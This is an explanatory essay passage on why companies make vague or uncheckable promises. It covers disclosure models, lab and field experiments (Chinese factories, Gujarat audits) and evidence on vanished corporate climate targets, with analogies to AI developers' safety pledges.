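| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.27 |

With no penalty, both companies report only the success. The penalty makes the 50% company report both results, but it makes the 80% company report nothing, so the public no longer learns even about that company's success. When the 80% company is silent, investors think it may not have its results yet and that its projects probably went well. Admitting a failure would spoil that impression. Investors would think less well of the 50% company if it stayed silent, so it needs the credit for its success, even if that means admitting the failure.

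At a penalty this high, a company with mixed results stays silent if its success rate is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that it learns each result. This threshold rises from 67% when θ is ½ to 91% when θ is 0.9, because investors become suspicious when a well-informed company reports nothing. Under a weaker penalty, companies with poor reputations disclose both results, those with the best reputations disclose nothing, and many of those in between report only the success.

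This gives companies a reason not to learn too much. Lyon and Maxwell find that a manager in their model never gains from a better system for tracking environmental results, and they see this as a case for public policies that encourage such systems. They also cite research that found many US firms decided against a standard environmental management system to limit public access to internal information.

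Some of the evidence on disclosure fits the model, which predicts that companies with risky reputations will disclose more when scrutiny increases. After the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space given to environmental matters in their annual reports. But the number of pages is a crude measure of openness, since a company could easily fill them with reassurance.

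The activist in the model cannot rely on punishing companies after their projects turn out badly, because a later failure does not prove that the company knew about the problem when it reported. Somebody has to examine the company's records at the time of the report. Similarly, if an AI model caused harm a year after release, the harm alone would not prove that the developer had hidden a worrying test result.

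Lyon and Maxwell's model covers reports about results, not promises about future conduct, and its activist follows a fixed rule instead of choosing a strategy. Even so, well-regarded developers might similarly commit to less if critics punish only broken commitments.

### Certifiers and goods that buyers cannot judge

A company can have an outside certifier vouch for its claims, but a certifier paid by sellers has its own reasons to reveal little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in some markets a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. The certifier can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

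Another invented example shows why. Quality varies evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and they assume that a product with no certificate is worth nothing. If the certifier publishes exact quality, only sellers whose quality exceeds the fee will pay it. The most profitable fee is ½, which half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of ¼ per seller in the market. If the certifier instead gives every seller the same certificate, buyers value a certified product at the average quality, ½. The certifier can then charge every seller just under ½ and earn almost twice as much, although buyers learn nothing about quality. Sellers pay because buyers would otherwise assume their products were worthless, so in this example the buyers' scepticism mainly benefits the certifier.

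According to Lizzeri, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, found that when sellers choose how much quality to provide, even a single certifier raises quality, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would get.

A certifier can have reasons other than greed for offering a simple pass mark. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, compare two US energy labels. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product has met a standard, while EnergyGuide is compulsory for large appliances and gives the exact energy use. When certification is voluntary, mediocre companies may stay out if the label gives an exact score, and more of them may take part if it shows only a pass. The public can then learn more overall from the pass mark.

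Certificates are especially important for credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. An AI model's safety against rare disasters is one example, and car repair is another. A driver whose car runs well after a repair cannot tell whether the garage replaced a part that was still working. Bad experiences therefore do little to discipline the garage, because customers may never know that they had one.

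Grossman suggests that a seller that cannot prove its quality may be able to guarantee an event that anyone can observe. For example, a lawyer can charge $10,000 for a case won and $1,000 for a case lost, instead of trying to explain a whole career to the client. In Grossman's model, even bad sellers offer a full warranty, because buyers take anything less as a sign of low quality. Grossman was surprised that real warranties were not more common, and noted that people cannot buy theft insurance from the company that sells them a burglar alarm. An AI developer could guarantee customers against a data leak. But a guarantee cannot cover harms that produce no observable event, such as the needless repair sold to the garage's customer.

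### When vague terms help the other side

Some vague agreements serve both parties. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, show that when a court cannot verify some of what the parties do, they often do best to leave other things unspecified too, even things the court could verify.

Suppose a restaurant buys fish from the same supplier every week, and a court could check the quantity but not the freshness. If the contract fixes the quantity at 50 kilograms, the restaurant has to pay for all 50 even when the fish is stale. If the contract leaves the quantity open, the restaurant can respond to stale fish by ordering less next time, which gives the supplier a reason to keep the fish fresh. In the multitask model, there is another reason to leave terms out of a contract, because a precise target can draw effort away from unmeasured work.

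Vagueness can also help a watchdog. In *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), an auditor knows an item's fair value and must accept or reject the figure a manager reports. If the auditor names the exact limit, the manager can report a figure right at it. Naming only a range gives the manager some guidance without revealing the limit, so the auditor can accept the manager's figure in some cases, and both gain. An outside evaluator of AI models might keep a test's exact pass mark private for the same reason.

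These arguments are only a weak defence of AI developers' vague promises. The restaurant can taste the fish and order less, but the public cannot check whether a developer has provided the "sufficient resources" it promised. Bernheim and Whinston's argument is a better defence of a government that declines to say how long its review of a new model will take, because the government could then extend the review if it saw signs of carelessness.

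### What the models predict about wording

The models lead to different expectations about how companies will phrase their promises, and some of these are open to testing.

| Model | Wording to expect | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice between two promises | Confident promises about conduct that nobody can see | Companies keep hidden promises as often as visible ones |
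| Unravelling | Exact figures from all but the worst companies | Audiences trust vague companies as much as precise ones |
| Dye | "We have no evidence of a problem" | Companies stay equally silent when everyone knows they have results |
| Lyon and Maxwell | Precise claims about single successes, or silence from well-regarded companies under pressure | Tougher penalties make well-regarded companies report their failures |
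| Lizzeri | "Certified", with no score | Certifiers without competitors choose to publish exact scores |
| Bernheim and Whinston | Open terms that the other party can use to respond | Open terms are most common where the other party can see nothing |

Actual documents mix checkable and uncheckable claims. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) classified 1,000 claims that companies made when they first sold shares to the public. Outsiders could check 28.2% of them directly and 57.1% indirectly, and the other 14.7% were aspirational. The researchers selected the claims, so these percentages may not be typical, and outsiders may lack the evidence to check even claims that are checkable in principle. Still, if unravelling worked fully, far more of the claims should be directly checkable.

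Wording alone rarely reveals a company's motive. The software in *Privacy Washing* could not distinguish deliberate vagueness from careless drafting, and a human reader would often have the same trouble. One way to tell is to see whether a developer will name a figure once the cost of its safety work becomes clear, as it should if it was vague only because it was uncertain.

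## Experiments on measured work, vague promises and auditors

The multitask model predicts that if an employer pays for quantity and cannot see quality, quality will fall. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested this prediction in five factories in China's Fujian province. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks and fitting components into clock modules. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5% of the products for quality and did not note who had made them. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to examine every unit and trace each defect to a worker.

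Each session lasted about three days. After a baseline period, half the workers got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The bonus was generous, adding about 40% to base pay in one session.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16% and the defect rate by 72%. The size of the increase in defects is doubtful. A quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms, although they report that the choice of number made no difference. In the raw averages, workers made 1.2% of all possible mistakes after the encouraging letter and 1.6% under the bonus, an increase of a third. Defects were rare enough that the output of good products still rose.

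Quality fell only among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. For them, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Workers already on piece rates produced only about 4% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues (2018) report the same split in the published version, and suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit, so the bonus had little effect. But the factories chose their own pay systems, so the two groups also had different employers and different tasks. If the explanation is right, another reward for speed may reduce caution only slightly at an AI developer that is already racing, because much of that caution has already been lost.

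Quality also tends to hold up when the employer can see it. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, which found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could observe it. They also cite a trial in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its referees for meeting a deadline. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, got no worse, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. Teachers' bonuses in Kenya and India did no harm to unrewarded measures, despite the worries of opponents of test-based pay. Hong and colleagues conclude that an employer who cannot pay for every part of a job should at least try to observe the unpaid parts and perhaps publicise them.

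### Rewarding work that nobody can prove

In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2004), students in Munich played employers and employees. The employee chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the employer earned ten times the product of the two. Eleven units of effort earned the employer 100 if split ten and one, but 300 if split six and five. Both players saw both efforts, but an enforceable contract could cover only one of the tasks.

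The employer could offer a piece rate for the enforceable task or announce a bonus it did not have to pay. Players were anonymous and had a new partner in every round. A selfish employer would therefore never pay the bonus, and a selfish employee would not work for it.

The voluntary bonus nevertheless worked far better. Employees on piece rates put an average of 9.0 units of effort into the paid task and 2.8 into the other, and their effort on the unpaid task fell to the minimum of 1 by the last two rounds. Under the bonus contracts, total effort was about the same, but employees divided it evenly between the tasks. Employers earned an average of 237 tokens from a bonus contract and 67 from a piece-rate contract, and employees also earned more under the bonus. Employers offered the bonus contract 267 times out of 330.

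Baker, Gibbons and Murphy had argued that employers pay such bonuses because a lasting relationship is valuable to them. In Munich, a sense of fairness was enough to make many employers pay, but not all. Employers paid no bonus in 45 of the 175 cases where an employee's total effort reached ten, and a quarter of the employees on bonus contracts did the minimum on both tasks. The comparison is also imperfect because employers chose their contracts, so those who offered piece rates may have differed from the rest.

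Some employers combined a piece rate with a generous fixed wage, hoping that employees would repay them with effort on the other task. Many employees took the money and did the minimum, and on average the employers lost money by being generous. Praise for an AI developer's new safety pledge is a similar reward, since the public gives it before seeing any of the work. Praising the work afterwards would be closer to the bonus, but outsiders would need to see the work, as the Munich employers could.

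The voluntary bonus may also lose its appeal when a contract can reward the overall result. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let employers choose between a bonus, a share of the revenue and a contract based on trust. A large majority chose the revenue share, which was also the most efficient option.

### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises about hidden conduct. In their game, a principal decides whether to work with an agent. If the principal declines, each gets $5. An agent who makes no effort keeps $14 and leaves the principal with nothing. If the agent makes an effort, the agent keeps $10, and the principal has a five-in-six chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing. A principal who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether the agent shirked or was unlucky.

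Without notes, 44% of the agents made the effort. When agents could first send the principal a non-binding handwritten note, 67% did. Successful partnerships, in which the principal took part and the agent made the effort, rose from 20% of pairs to 50%. Raising the payment for declining to $7 made cooperation rarer, but notes still increased the share of agents who made the effort from 25% to 49%. Notes from the principal to the agent had no such effect.

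*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, so that the experimenters could not find out what each student did. This was meant to rule out concern for the opinion of outsiders as the reason the students behaved well. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

A prewritten promise had much less effect than a handwritten note. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let agents send only a prewritten promise or nothing, and behaviour was much the same as when no messages were possible. A company's published pledge is probably closer to the prewritten promise, because lawyers may have edited it and it addresses nobody in particular.

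Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation was guilt. A promise raises the other person's hopes, and people dislike disappointing hopes they know about. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated guilt from a simple preference for keeping one's word. In the experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to share if chance put them in charge of the money. Vanberg then gave half of those in charge a new partner and let them read the promise that partner had received from somebody else. The new partner did not know about the switch, so their hopes were unchanged.

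Students who still faced their original partner kept their promise 73% of the time. Those whose new partner had received a promise from somebody else shared only 54% of the time, even though they thought the partner's expectations were about as high. The rate was almost the same, 52%, when the new partner had received no promise. People seem to feel much more bound by their own promises than by promises they inherit. This may weaken corporate pledges, because the executives who have to honour a pledge often didn't make it.

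### Vague words in place of lies

The models of disclosure assume that companies cannot lie, or that outsiders would catch them if they did. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (2010, published 2011), Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters gave students at Tilburg University the opportunity to lie, and then a way to avoid lying.

Two players each decide whether to contribute to a joint project. For each unit contributed, the contributor gets back 0, 0.75 or 1.5 units, with equal probability, and the partner benefits too. Only the leader knows the value, and the follower sees whether the leader contributes before deciding. If the value is 0.75, both do better when both contribute, but a follower who knows the value gains by keeping the unit and relying on the leader's contribution. A follower who knows only that the value is 0.75 or 1.5 expects to get back 1.125 units and should contribute. The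 leader therefore has a reason to hide a value of 0.75.

In one version, the leader had to state a single value. In another, the leader could also name several values or send a blank message. The table shows the messages leaders sent when the true value was 0.75.

| Leader's message when the value was middling | Single values only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
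| A false single value | 72% | 32% |
| "0.75 or 1.5" | – | 12% |
| Blank | – | 18% |
| Other combinations | – | 10% |

When leaders could send vague messages, they told far fewer outright lies but admitted the middling value no less often, so the vague messages replaced lies rather than honest admissions. If companies behave the same way, a rule that forces them to be precise could lead to more false statements unless somebody checks what they say.

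Leaders usually announced high values precisely and were vague in only 19% of those cases, compared with 40% of the middling cases. A vague message was therefore a warning that the value might not be high, consistent with the unravelling argument, but followers missed it. When the leader contributed, followers also contributed 87% of the time after "1.5", 79% after a blank message and 71% after "0.75 or 1.5", and these differences were not statistically significant.

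In this version, followers also contributed 74% of the time after the leader openly said "0.75", compared with 33% when messages could only state single values, so the vague words alone do not explain their behavior. With more messages to interpret, followers seem to have stopped paying attention to them and copied the leader instead. Copying the leader also benefited both players on average in this game, whereas a company's vagueness may benefit only the company.

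### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court set up the system in 1996 because the regulator's inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and send the results to the regulator. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency can win more business. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

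Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They selected about half the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
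- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

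The researchers also did backchecks at some of the other plants, without warning the auditors there. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

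Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant, and the share of readings falsely reported this way fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the result. Some distortion remained, because too many particle readings still fell just below the limit.

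About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants, including those that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants whose waste water got no further treatment averaged 191.

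Many readings were so far above the limit that a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The average effect also depends partly on a few very high readings under the ordinary system, and capping the most extreme ones reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were probably genuine, since the plants had records of violations.

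The experiment tested the four parts only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the backchecks, and without checks auditors could pocket a higher fee without reporting more accurately. This is plausible, but someone who copied only the random assignment, or only the central pool, could not count on the same results.

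The regulator behind the audits could also impose real penalties. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities, its harshest measures, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. This probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Without penalties, honest reports might not have changed anything at the plants.

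Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

### From students and textile plants to large companies

An agent who shirked in Charness and Dufwenberg's game gained $4 at the expense of one stranger. A company that skips a safety test may save millions, and the decision may pass through many people, none of whom wrote the pledge or will meet anyone it protects. Guilt is probably weaker under those conditions. However, the experiments deliberately removed reputation, which a large company has good reason to protect. They show that some people keep promises nobody enforces, but the student subjects' rates of 67% or 73% cannot be used to estimate how often a corporation will.

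The results on vagueness may apply more widely, because anyone with too much to interpret could make the followers' mistake. Investors and journalists have more experience than students, but they also have far more documents to read. The factory evidence is even more realistic, since the workers were doing their normal jobs and did not know about the experiment. But it covers individuals over a few days, whereas a company can respond to a new measure over several years by moving whole teams.

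The Gujarat plants were real businesses facing real penalties, but they were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of capital each, and most made textiles. A large company has more power to resist an auditor it did not choose. It also takes longer to understand, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn about a client. Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI, which has only a handful of companies and few qualified auditors.

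Agencies can also check pollution readings by repeating them, which isn't possible with many corporate promises, such as a promise of "sufficient resources." If two agencies take the same sample at the same outlet with the same method and get very different results, that is good evidence that one of them is wrong.

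## What happened to corporate climate pledges

A promise to cut emissions by a fifth by 2020 is among the easiest corporate promises to check, because it names an amount and a deadline, and the result is measured in tonnes. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced what became of such targets at 1,041 companies. Of these, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without giving a result.

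The data come from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies about their emissions on behalf of investors. Jiang and colleagues kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's Scope 1 emissions, which come from its own sites and vehicles, or its Scope 2 emissions, which come from generating the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of 24%. The researchers left out companies that had stopped answering the survey, so the 320 companies were still answering it but no longer mentioned the target.

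Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. When 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that the 320 companies include some that quietly dropped a target they expected to miss and others that replaced their target with a more ambitious one. As a group, they cut emissions about as fast as the companies that met their targets, although they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Only 15% of them dropped out in 2020, so the pandemic explains few of the cases.

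The researchers could work out the results for vanished targets that covered total emissions, and 63% of the companies with those targets would have missed them. If the same share applied to all 320 companies, about 200 more missed their targets. The failure rate would then be about 28%, more than three times what companies reported. But over a third of the companies that the researchers could check would have met their targets, so hiding failure does not explain why those companies stayed quiet.

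Most companies therefore probably met their targets, although the figure of 633 is slightly generous. A company with several targets counted as successful if it met one and reported no failures, even if another target had vanished.

### Who noticed the failures

| | Met target | Missed target | Stopped reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 | 88 | 320 |
| Issued a press release about the result | 12 | 0 | 0 |
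| Got news coverage of the result | 48 | 3 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". The three companies whose failures reached the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them in their own reports. The researchers found no sign that journalists had uncovered a failure themselves, but they searched headlines for words like "miss" and "short of", so they may have overlooked articles that mentioned a failure only in the text.

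Headlines announced the failures of Kraft Heinz and FedEx. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz shares performed 5.8% worse than market movements would predict, and FedEx shares 4.2% worse. Both companies also received shareholder proposals on environmental matters the following year. Other news could easily have moved the two share prices over that period. But if the coverage did hurt them, it penalized companies that had told the truth. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, penalizing half-truths can lead companies to say nothing, and penalizing admissions of failure would give them an even stronger reason to stay silent.

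The 88 companies as a group seem to have suffered very little. Compared with companies that met their targets, they saw no significant difference in:

- their share prices in the three days around the release of the results;
- the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, which the researchers could track only for US companies;
- the tone of news about their environmental record;
- the environmental scores that two rating firms, MSCI and Asset4, gave them.

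Jiang and colleagues tested whether investors had expected the failures, whether investors forgave companies that had set ambitious targets or been hit hard by the pandemic, and whether emissions hardly matter in some of the industries. They found that none of these explained the result. The only penalty they found was a lower MSCI score for companies that had missed easy targets.

This is good evidence that no large, quick penalty followed, but weaker evidence that there was no penalty. With only 88 failures, the comparison could miss a modest effect. It also ends in 2021, and CDP released the 2020 results to investors in October of that year, so it would miss slower reactions from customers or regulators.

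Announcing a target, by contrast, brought immediate rewards. In the same sample, 89 companies got news coverage when they announced their targets, compared with 51 when the targets expired. After the announcements, the long-term tone of environmental news about the companies improved significantly, as did their scores from both rating firms. Jiang and colleagues worry that this amounts to a "free lunch". The developer choosing between two promises in the earlier example would then get praise in advance and face an expected penalty close to zero, even for a promise that outsiders can check.

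The same researchers later found that some companies do lose market value when they announce emissions targets. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) collected 2,417 announcements made between 2006 and 2023, whereas their first study had tested share prices around only 90. Over five days, share prices fell by an average of 0.235% relative to what investors would otherwise have expected. They fell further when the company had an outside check on its emissions data, a longer history of publishing that data or a better environmental score. The companies whose shares fell most later made larger cuts in emissions relative to their size.

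Investors therefore seem able to tell, at least roughly, which companies intend to keep their pledges, and they treat keeping a pledge as an expense. A company that doesn't intend to keep its pledge may get better press and higher scores than one that does, while its share price barely moves. Jiang and colleagues find some support for two reasons a company might still make a costly pledge. It may want protection against future climate regulation, or its executives' pay may be tied to environmental results.

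### More targets vanished where disclosure was compulsory

Perhaps surprisingly, companies were more likely to stop reporting on their targets in countries that require them to publish environmental information. In those countries, 34% of companies stopped reporting, 57% met their targets and 9% admitted missing them. Elsewhere, 22% stopped reporting, 71% met their targets and 7% admitted missing them.

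Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies under compulsory disclosure may face more pressure to succeed, which would make a visible failure more damaging and quietly dropping a target more attractive. The researchers compare this to companies leaving the stock market to escape financial regulation. Alternatively, companies in other countries may claim success on weaker evidence. In that case, compulsory disclosure would not be making targets vanish, and some of the successes reported in other countries would not be real.

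A third possibility is that companies may have reported on some of the vanished targets elsewhere. A company that stopped mentioning a target to CDP could have accounted for it in a legally required report, and companies under compulsory disclosure had more opportunity to do so. The researchers read sustainability reports only for the 88 companies with known failures, so they could have missed this. The countries also differ in many other ways. Targets vanished less often where the press was freer, for example, and at companies whose emissions got more news coverage.

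This evidence suggests that a general duty to publish environmental information doesn't make companies account for every old target, but it is too weak to show that compulsory disclosure backfires. Jiang and colleagues favoured a more specific proposed US rule, which would have made companies disclose their emissions targets and report progress every year. They also suggested fixed dates for announcing results, as companies have for earnings. The US regulator adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it a month later, and proposed rescinding it in May 2026.

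An AI developer could drop a promise in the same way, by publishing a new safety framework that leaves it out. Readers would notice only if they compared the two versions. Requiring developers to list each earlier promise and state what became of it would make it harder to drop one unnoticed, and nobody would have to judge whether the promise had been a good one.

### What a met target proves

The companies in these data assessed their own performance, and they have a lot of freedom in how they count emissions. According to IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by a factor of about two, enough to make the same company look like a leader or a laggard.

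Tonello's *Emission Impossible* describes how the online marketplace eBay reported its delivery emissions in two ways. In 2025 the company calculated them with updated industry figures, and by that measure it was off track for its 2030 goal. It later reissued the report with the older figures, explaining that they made comparison with earlier years easier. That explanation is reasonable, but the change also put off the bad news. An auditor could confirm that either version followed its stated method.

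Still, the 633 successes were more than clever accounting. Companies that met their targets reported larger cuts from real changes, such as greater energy efficiency and more renewable power, than companies that missed theirs. The companies supplied these figures too, but in answer to a separate survey question.

It is harder to tell whether the promises caused the cuts. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, point out that a company's emissions can fall because it sold a factory or because its local grid became cleaner. A company facing a carbon price can also work out how much the price will make it cut anyway, announce that amount as a voluntary target, and keep its promise without doing anything extra.

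It is also possible to underestimate what a target achieved. Suppose two otherwise identical companies emit the same amount, one because it pays a carbon price and the other because it set itself a target. Someone who did not know about the carbon price would conclude that the target had achieved nothing. Success rates alone therefore cannot show how much good the promises did.

### Progress towards 2030 and 2050

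The Conference Board, a business research group, supplied the figures in Tonello's July 2026 article. In 2025, 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target. Among those with a Scope 1 target, 58% reported that these emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. The share was 40% for Scope 2 and 62% for Scope 3, which covers emissions from suppliers and customers.

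These companies haven't missed their targets yet. A company can have flat emissions for four years and still meet its target by replacing its dirtiest plant, and 2021 may be an unusually low starting point because of the pandemic. But only 24% of the sustainability executives polled were confident about most of their company's targets. When asked what might lead their company to delay or change a target, 55% cited cost or competition for capital, including from AI projects.

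Median Scope 2 emissions at S&P 500 companies fell by 39% between 2021 and 2025 when calculated from the local grid, but by 59% when companies could count their contracts and certificates for renewable power. The larger drop partly reflects those purchases. Some companies, including Nvidia, reported zero Scope 2 emissions by the second method while still drawing on grids that burn fossil fuels.

Many of today's targets will change before their deadlines. Of the US-listed companies in a Harvard database that announced an emissions reduction target, 83% revised it before the target year (Salvador, 2026, *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*). A revision may toughen a target or correct it after a merger. But among the world's 50 largest listed companies, more have recently weakened or dropped targets than strengthened them (Net Zero Tracker, 2026, *Net Zero Stocktake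 2026*). Most of the weakening has happened since 2024, especially at banks, other financial companies, and oil and gas companies. Some companies kept their headline net-zero target but applied it to fewer emissions, or began to call a commitment an aspiration.

Such a company is hard to catch because it never reports a failure and its most visible promise is still on its website. Net Zero Tracker found that 92% of the governments and companies it follows had kept the same or a similar target status, but that figure would not show changes to the detailed terms of those targets.

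Independent reviewers agree that most long-term plans are weak, though their standards differ:

| Reviewer | Companies reviewed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Net Zero Tracker | 1,957 large listed companies, 1,246 of them with net-zero targets | 11% of those with targets meet all seven minimum criteria, up from 7% a year earlier |
| Transition Pathway Initiative | More than 550 companies in 12 sectors | 30% have targets for 2050 in line with 1.5°C of warming, up from 9% in 2020 |
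| NewClimate Institute | 55 large companies over four editions | None rated "high integrity" overall |

The second row comes from Amin (2026), *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?*, and the third from NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026). NewClimate reads each company's documents in much more detail than the other two, but it picks only 20 to 25 large companies a year. A grade that no company has ever achieved also does little to help readers tell good companies from bad ones.

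Amin found that companies' long-term targets were more often consistent with the Paris Agreement's goals than their near-term ones. Even if companies met their targets, about three-quarters would fall short of those goals in 2027–28 and in 2035, compared with 56% in 2050. Companies may expect cleaner technology to get cheaper, which would be a sensible reason to leave the largest cuts until later, but the delay also benefits executives who will have retired by 2050.

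Even a precise target with outside approval can allow a company's emissions to rise substantially. In May 2025 the Science Based Targets initiative, a body that checks corporate climate targets, validated the fashion company Shein's targets. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* calculates that Shein's 2030 target would let its emissions more than double from their 2021 level.

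### Separating specific targets from vague ones

Researchers who count climate targets must decide which statements are specific enough to count. Aldy and colleagues, who built the Harvard database, include a statement only if it refers to the future, names the type of target, gives an amount and includes a target year. "We will cut our emissions by 30% by 2030" would qualify, but "we are committed to a low-carbon future" would not. They use a separate category for statements that a company intends to set a target some day.

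The researchers applied this test to the reports of 2,986 US-listed companies from 2000 to 2024 and found that about 1,000 had targets to reduce emissions. Research assistants read the reports first, and a language model then searched them independently so that people could check any disagreements. Finally, the researchers emailed each company its entry so that it could correct any errors.

A statement can pass all four parts of the test and still be hard to enforce. The power company Constellation Energy promises entirely carbon-free electricity by 2040, "subject to policy support and technology advancements". The pledge includes an amount and a date, but if the company falls short, it can blame the government or the technology, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

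Aldy and colleagues also tried using the language model GPT-4o to look for targets in three business publications. It found articles about the climate or environmental activities of 374 companies in the database and identified 27 of those companies as having targets. All 27 did, but the model missed another 301, so it found only 8% of the companies with targets. It may have missed some because the articles never mentioned their targets.

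Software did better at the narrower task of deciding whether a headline referred to a company's emissions target. Jiang and colleagues had a GPT model classify about 12,000 headlines this way for their study of announcements. It agreed with human judgement on 95 of 100 headlines they had set aside as a test. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 600 of the 12,000. Random errors would probably make an average share price reaction harder to detect rather than create one.

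CDP's survey data also has gaps. By 2023, it omitted 58% of the large US-listed companies known to have targets. This matters less for the targets that expired in 2020, because companies set many of those in the early 2010s, when CDP's coverage was much better. But the survey can't show how often companies broke promises they made only on their own websites.

### Can a pledge bind a company later?

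Some scholars defend "aspirational talk," in which a company announces a goal that it doesn't yet know how to reach. Employees can cite the goal when they ask for funding, and critics can hold the company to it. If critics attack every promise that goes beyond a company's current practice, companies may stop making promises, and that pressure would disappear.

Net-zero pledges are a good test because most companies that make them cannot know how they will reach net zero. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) describe three possibilities in *Corporate net zero targets*. A pledge may be mostly for show. It may be a sincere goal for a company that is waiting for cheaper technology or clearer policy before it acts. Or it may focus managers' attention and lead them to set up committees, budgets and nearer-term targets. Only in the third case should visible changes follow soon after the pledge.

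Dietz and Hastreiter studied a sample of large companies in which the number with climate pledges rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. They compared companies before and after pledging with similar companies that had not yet pledged. Matching the companies by size, emissions, region, sector and the quality of their climate management left 906.

Emissions tended to fall after a pledge, particularly two or three years later, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Companies that made pledges did not improve their basic practices relative to other companies, partly because those without pledges were catching up, but they did improve some of the more demanding, strategic practices. The improvement often began shortly before the pledge, and companies that already managed climate issues well were more likely to make one.

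Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that pledges are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". That is fair, but the timing is a problem for the defence of aspirational talk. If practices improve before the announcement, the company may have been preparing for it, or the pledge may advertise a change that was already under way and would have happened without it. The data on emissions and management end in 2023 at the latest, so a slow effect could still appear.

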